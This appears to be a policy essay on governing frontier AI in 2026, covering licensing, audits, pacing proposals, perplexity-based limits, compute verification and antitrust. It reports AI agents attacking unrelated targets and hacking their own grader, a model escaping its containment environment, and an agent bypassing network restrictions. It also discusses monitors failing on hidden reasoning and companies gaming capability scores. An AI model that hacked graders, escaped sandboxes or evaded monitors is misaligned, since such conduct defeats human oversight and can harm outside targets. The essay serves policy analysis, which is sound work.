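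The federal government acted much faster in 2026 when it used powers it already had. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the sequence. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from the public. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and by 8 July it had approval for a full release.

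The episode is good evidence that officials can stop a release within weeks. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticises Trump, objects that the administration finalised its framework for such decisions in August but kept it secret. A president could use a system like this to favour friendly companies, and outsiders would struggle to tell. The think tank therefore wants Congress to define this power, require disclosure and let companies go to court.

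Older cases vary much more:

| What happened | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| A medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans in autumn 1937 | Congress required companies to test drugs for safety before selling them, June 1938 | About 8 months |
| Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956 | Congress created the agency that is now the Federal Aviation Administration, August 1958 | Almost 26 months |
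| Hijackers attacked New York and Washington in September 2001 | Congress put airport security under federal control, November 2001 | 10 weeks |
| Pfizer requested emergency authorisation for its COVID vaccine in November 2020 | The drug regulator granted it, December 2020 | 3 weeks |
| Scientists warned in 1974 that common chemicals could destroy the ozone layer | Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years |
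| The US environmental regulator banned most asbestos products in 1989, and a court overturned most of the ban in 1991 | The regulator banned the last type still in use, March 2024 | 35 years after the first ban |

Two of the quick responses depended on earlier preparation. Congress had been debating a new drug law since 1933, so it had a bill to work from when the poisonings happened. The regulator could authorise the vaccine within weeks because Congress had created the emergency procedure in 2004.

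The first three cases are less reassuring about permanent harm, because Congress acted only after people had died. The ozone treaty prevented most of the damage scientists feared, but it took 13 years. The asbestos case shows the danger of setting the legal standard too high, because the court ruled that the regulator had not shown that less burdensome rules would fail.

### Can rules adjust as AI improves?

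Those who think regulation can keep pace want laws that take effect when AI reaches a certain ability, or that let a regulator change the details. Congress then wouldn't have to pass a new law for each generation of models.

One way for the law to keep up is to have rules take effect when a model reaches a measured level of capability. A threshold based on hacking ability would cover a model that could hack well but took little computation to train, which a threshold based on training computation would miss. But capability is hard to measure. METR is running out of tasks hard enough for the best models, and its eleven weeks at Anthropic did not settle whether the company had crossed its own threshold for accelerated research. A regulator could reduce this problem by assuming that a model has crossed a threshold unless its developer can show otherwise.

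Incident reporting gives regulators evidence before they know exactly which rules they need. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline would have made OpenAI report the breach almost four weeks earlier, though it would not have helped OpenAI notice it any sooner.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as injury or property loss, so a breach like the Medicare one might not qualify. The July version of the FRONTIER Act listed loss of control as a reportable incident in itself. It also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

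Independent auditors could update their tests without waiting for legislators. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports this approach, argues that "freezing" a perfect set of rules would not work and that competing verifiers could adapt faster. But at the recent pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about tenfold between annual audits, or threefold between twice-yearly ones. Auditors would probably need to return whenever a developer trained a much stronger model.

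Auditors also need independence from the companies they check. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but companies that choose and pay their auditors can still put pressure on them.

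Government evaluators stationed inside AI companies would see more than visiting auditors. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can learn a lot from internal data, although METR needed the company's permission and had to accept its redactions. A law could give government evaluators a right to the data.

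Regulators with access may still fail to act, though. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. They had found many of the bank's problems but did not force it to fix them in time.

Evaluators need someone with the power to act on what they find, and Congress can grant that power in advance. A bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act would serve a similar purpose while the regulator wrote its permanent rules. These powers would not work on a model whose files are already public, so officials would have to use them before release.

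### Do regulators have enough staff and access?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test every model before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to do the tests, and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

The small number of companies makes this easier. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government testing could be set up faster than a private industry of assessors, and be more independent. Putting a team the size of METR's at Anthropic in each of five companies would take fewer than thirteen people. They would cover only the pace of AI research, so a regulator that also tested for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control would need many more. Recruitment may be harder than funding, because developers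 want the same people and can pay them far more.

### Will early rules fix the wrong target?

The EU's experience supports this worry. The Commission proposed the AI Act about a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators then had to rework it to cover generative models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU "scrambled" to do this. The original proposal focused on particular uses, such as hiring, but a general-purpose model can have thousands of uses.

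Correcting the mistake took time and made the Act more complex, but legislators added rules for general-purpose models before it passed, and those rules began to apply before the high-risk ones. SB 53 partly avoids the problem by making each company publish its own safety framework, which the company can revise as its models change, but a company may choose weak safeguards. Letting a regulator set and update minimum standards, as the SAFE AI Act would, seems a better compromise, provided the regulator has the staff to do it.

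### Do heavy rules protect large firms?

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more revenue, so strict rules may keep smaller rivals out. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply in 2018, provides some evidence of this. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the law led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to disappear and halved the number of new ones.

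That law covers small app makers as well as large companies, whereas most of the duties in the frontier AI laws fall on very large developers. New York's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's requirements also vary with a developer's size, its sponsors say, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

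Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the June draft a giveaway to "a handful of trillion-dollar companies", but they mainly objected to the override of state laws. The laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition among AI developers. An audit also costs little compared with training a frontier model, which is already too expensive for most companies. The rules would become a greater obstacle if falling costs let smaller companies build models with the same dangerous abilities, because legislators would then have to either exempt those companies or make them pay for the same tests.

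## Could developers and governments slow down together?

Developers and the American government have agreed on audits, but nobody has agreed to a limit on what AI can do. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, so several heads of AI companies now want everyone to slow down at once. Others want governments to ban superintelligence. Most proposals are clearer about what they would limit than about who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated.

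### From pacing to prohibition

Amodei set out a plan in his September essay. He had become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

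1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law stands in the way.
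3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit he wants is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors. If a developer finished a stronger model every four months, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers working with the previous model for three of those four months. That would weaken the feedback loop, but it would not limit how much more capable each new model could be.

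Altman and Brockman made OpenAI's proposal on 30 November. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with developers showing that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, read OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

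Supporters of a ban would put the burden of proof on developers. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

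| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate of unchecked progress | Evaluators inside each company | Companies at first, then governments |
| Amodei, November 2026 | How soon a new model may help build the next one, and the overall pace | Embedded evaluators and auditors | The government, by law |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | How far AI exceeds people | Not stated | Not stated |
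| Public statement, October 2025 | Any development of superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated |

One advantage of a ban over a fixed-length pause is that it ends when somebody has solved the problem rather than on a set date. But a developer can't be sure in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so to be safe, a government would have to forbid something measurable that comes earlier. Supporters of a ban therefore need a good measure of capability as much as supporters of pacing do.

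### Can one number measure intelligence?

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. It applies to a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before any reinforcement learning. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of one) that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity = e^loss

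A lower loss means better predictions. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its published figures translate like this:

| Stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
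|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Models began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

OpenAI's chief scientist makes the case for using this number in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Improvements in prediction should therefore be visible before anyone knows which new abilities they will bring. He proposes that developers commit to not crossing a common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors of a model's written reasoning. He expects today's monitors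 to become less reliable as models improve.

Perplexity also captures gains in software efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone. Cotra called it a natural measure to build limits around.

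Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December by publishing his own company's curve and explaining why he would not rely on it. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. His figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out, show how much that leaves out:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
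|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The gap extends beyond these four models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Pretraining has improved a great deal since then, so the score may be more informative about the newest models than it was about those of 2024 and 2025.

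Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Training that rewards high scores can also reward cheating, so he has reason to fear results like the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked their own grader.

His third objection is that companies could game the score. The rule would stop a company only once its model's loss fell too low, so a company would cheat by making its model look worse. For example, it might change the format of the test so that the text looked less familiar to the model.

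Even honest companies would struggle to compare results. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 76. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58. The second model appears to have passed the 0.68 mark, but only because it uses more tokens.

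Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix that, but each company also tests on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves. An independent evaluator could compare more than the slopes by testing every company's models on the same secret text. Ord also said the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text.

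The two companies are closer to agreement than this exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" from the start, and Kaplan offered to share data and wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Neither has proposed a number for the first limit. Pachocki writes that he does not know which abilities will appear in the 0.68–0.70 window. Until somebody does, any number would be partly a guess about where the danger begins.

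### Checking a limit on computing power

Counting chips is easier than measuring what AI systems can do. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and a data centre that trains frontier models needs a lot of electricity and cooling. A government could track chips from the factory and look for large buildings in satellite images, much as Epoch AI did at Huawei's site in Horinger. It would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

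In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check developers' claims about their training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The chip's owner would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat a few short stretches to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. A developer who lied about the size of a run would have to account for the rest of the chips' time. The scheme requires chips with secure logging, access for inspectors, and owners who accept the risk to their trade secrets.

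Small computing sites are the weak point of a joint slowdown. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 of these chips, could do the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4 in about a week. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need 19 months, which leaves time for somebody to notice or for an informer to come forward. But if software efficiency triples every year, the same cluster would need only three weeks after three years, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

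Satellite estimates are also rough, as Horinger showed, so a country could hide a lot of computing power at a known site. The chips that serve customers can also run experiments or reinforcement learning, which a rule about pretraining alone would not cover.

Limits of that kind require monitors inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

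In its work with Anthropic this autumn, METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. Outsiders can therefore judge how far to trust a conclusion, but not whether it is right. That might be enough for a pacing agreement, because rivals need to know only whether a company has kept to the limit, and an evaluator they all trust could tell them without publishing any secrets.

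### What the companies have done so far

OpenAI has stopped training its most capable models twice. It first paused in August, after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September, after the security upgrades it had made following the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

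OpenAI announced the second pause in a document of 25 September, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 summarises it in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Five days before the announcement, an agent had bypassed the network restrictions of its test environment. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its newest generation of models, and stopped using them internally with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running as usual. The company said it would not restart the affected training run and might pause again.

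Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. The pause is good evidence that a leading developer will stop for a while when its own containment has failed. It is weaker evidence about pacing, because OpenAI was repairing a known fault and had a commercial interest in doing so. It would be harder to stop because the next model *might* be too capable, when nothing had visibly failed.

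Anthropic, which had its own incidents over the summer, moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training. It has also delayed its next model by at least six weeks. It could take all of these steps without action from other companies.

The closest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed at the end of September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was considering turning it into regulation (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Altman has suggested discussing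 perplexity as part of the standards that the companies promised to develop. The accord could therefore become a limit on the pace of development, but for now a company can comply with it and still develop AI as fast as it likes.

### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, responded to the calls for pacing by saying that companies are free to slow down. Each company can do so alone, but it is much less clear whether several may agree to, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell.

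Good intentions are not a reliable defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a ban by a professional society of engineers on its members competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts might reject a safety defence of an agreement between AI companies to hold back better models for the same reason, however dangerous the models were.

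On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers will need to show an actual agreement, and several executives publicly praising the same idea is weak evidence of one. But the suit may make company lawyers more cautious about the private conversations that a real agreement would need.

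There are at least three ways round the problem:

- Congress could exempt agreements on AI safety. Most of the antitrust experts whose views the US Chamber of Commerce collected in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.
- Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Its answer gives them some comfort, but it does not stop private lawsuits.
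- A law could impose the same limit on everyone. Competitors may generally lobby together for a law, and they break no agreement rules by obeying it.

The last of these is the safest legally, and it removes the temptation to cheat on a voluntary deal. It depends on Congress, where one current bill would let a regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh notes, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

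### Would China join?

An American limit would be easier to defend if China accepted one too. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this. A hotline requires neither country to give anything up, which is probably why it came first.

Earlier arms control suggests how agreement might grow from there. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Very large training runs resemble the detectable tests, while algorithmic research and small experiments are more like the underground ones. To check limits on that smaller-scale work, China and the United States would both have to let inspectors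 into their data centres.

Amodei wants to negotiate while "holding the line on export controls". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would like to sell China more chips, has disagreed with him about the controls all year. The controls give China a reason to negotiate, since it might gain access to chips by accepting limits. They also give it a reason to be suspicious, because if both countries moved at the same pace, the United States would stay ahead. China's government does not appear to be racing toward superintelligence, so it may have little to lose from a limit, but it may also see little reason to accept foreign inspectors to stop something it was not planning.

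### The costs of waiting

A serious moral argument against a slowdown is that if AI will cure diseases, every month of delay means some people die who would have lived. Amodei is sympathetic to this argument. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. OpenAI says AI is already helping to find treatments and defend against cyberattacks, and considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

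Delaying AI saves lives overall only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh the deaths AI would have prevented sooner. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths. A one-year delay would postpone every later benefit by a year, so about 30 million more people would die, even if the cures arrive gradually. If a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, the delay must reduce its risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. If it would kill 100 million people, the threshold is 30 percentage points.

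The calculation is crude. It ignores economic growth, which is a reason not to delay, and future generations, whose lives are a strong reason to avoid extinction. It also treats every death alike, although a catastrophe would kill many young people with decades ahead of them. But it shows why people disagree about delay. Anyone who thinks human extinction is a real possibility, and that a year of work could make it even slightly less likely, should favour a year's delay, while someone who expects only limited disasters should require a much larger reduction in risk to justify it.

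Pacing would do less harm than the calculation suggests if it slowed progress without stopping it. Companies that worked at half speed for a year would lose six months of progress. Some benefits also don't depend on newer models, because hospitals and laboratories are still far from making full use of the ones they have.

Slowing down reduces risk by less if someone else might take the lead. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a careful developer can cut it to 7% by taking an extra year, but there is a 20% chance that a careless rival overtakes it, in which case the risk is 20%. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 20%, or 9.6%. The extra year still reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points, but that is barely enough to justify the delay. If Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China is right, a one-year pause that China did not join could use up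 the whole lead. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but a much weaker objection to a shared limit that both sides can check.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, objects to the people making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked for it to slow down. The company had just had two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Holding everyone to the current pace would help keep Anthropic ahead, and rules it already follows would burden it less than its rivals.

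Amodei can reply that he wants outsiders to check his company and a law to bind it, and that two rivals, OpenAI's Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, responded favourably. This is a better answer to the charge of self-regulation than to the charge of entrenchment, because a limit might also protect their large companies from newcomers. Karpf's argument is mainly a reason for elected governments to set the pace, and it does not show that the present pace is safe.

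The value of an extra year would depend most on how people used it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because models then could barely act in the world or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models a rich source of evidence and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

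That is a judgement by someone whose company would do much of the work, and nobody can check it in advance. Pachocki's idea of tying the limit to a milestone would make it easier to check afterwards. The delay would have produced a concrete result if, by the end of the year, researchers could monitor models whose written reasoning no longer reveals their plans, and the method caught deliberately planted misbehaviour in tests run by outsiders. If researchers had only longer safety reports, the companies would face the same decision again with a smaller lead.
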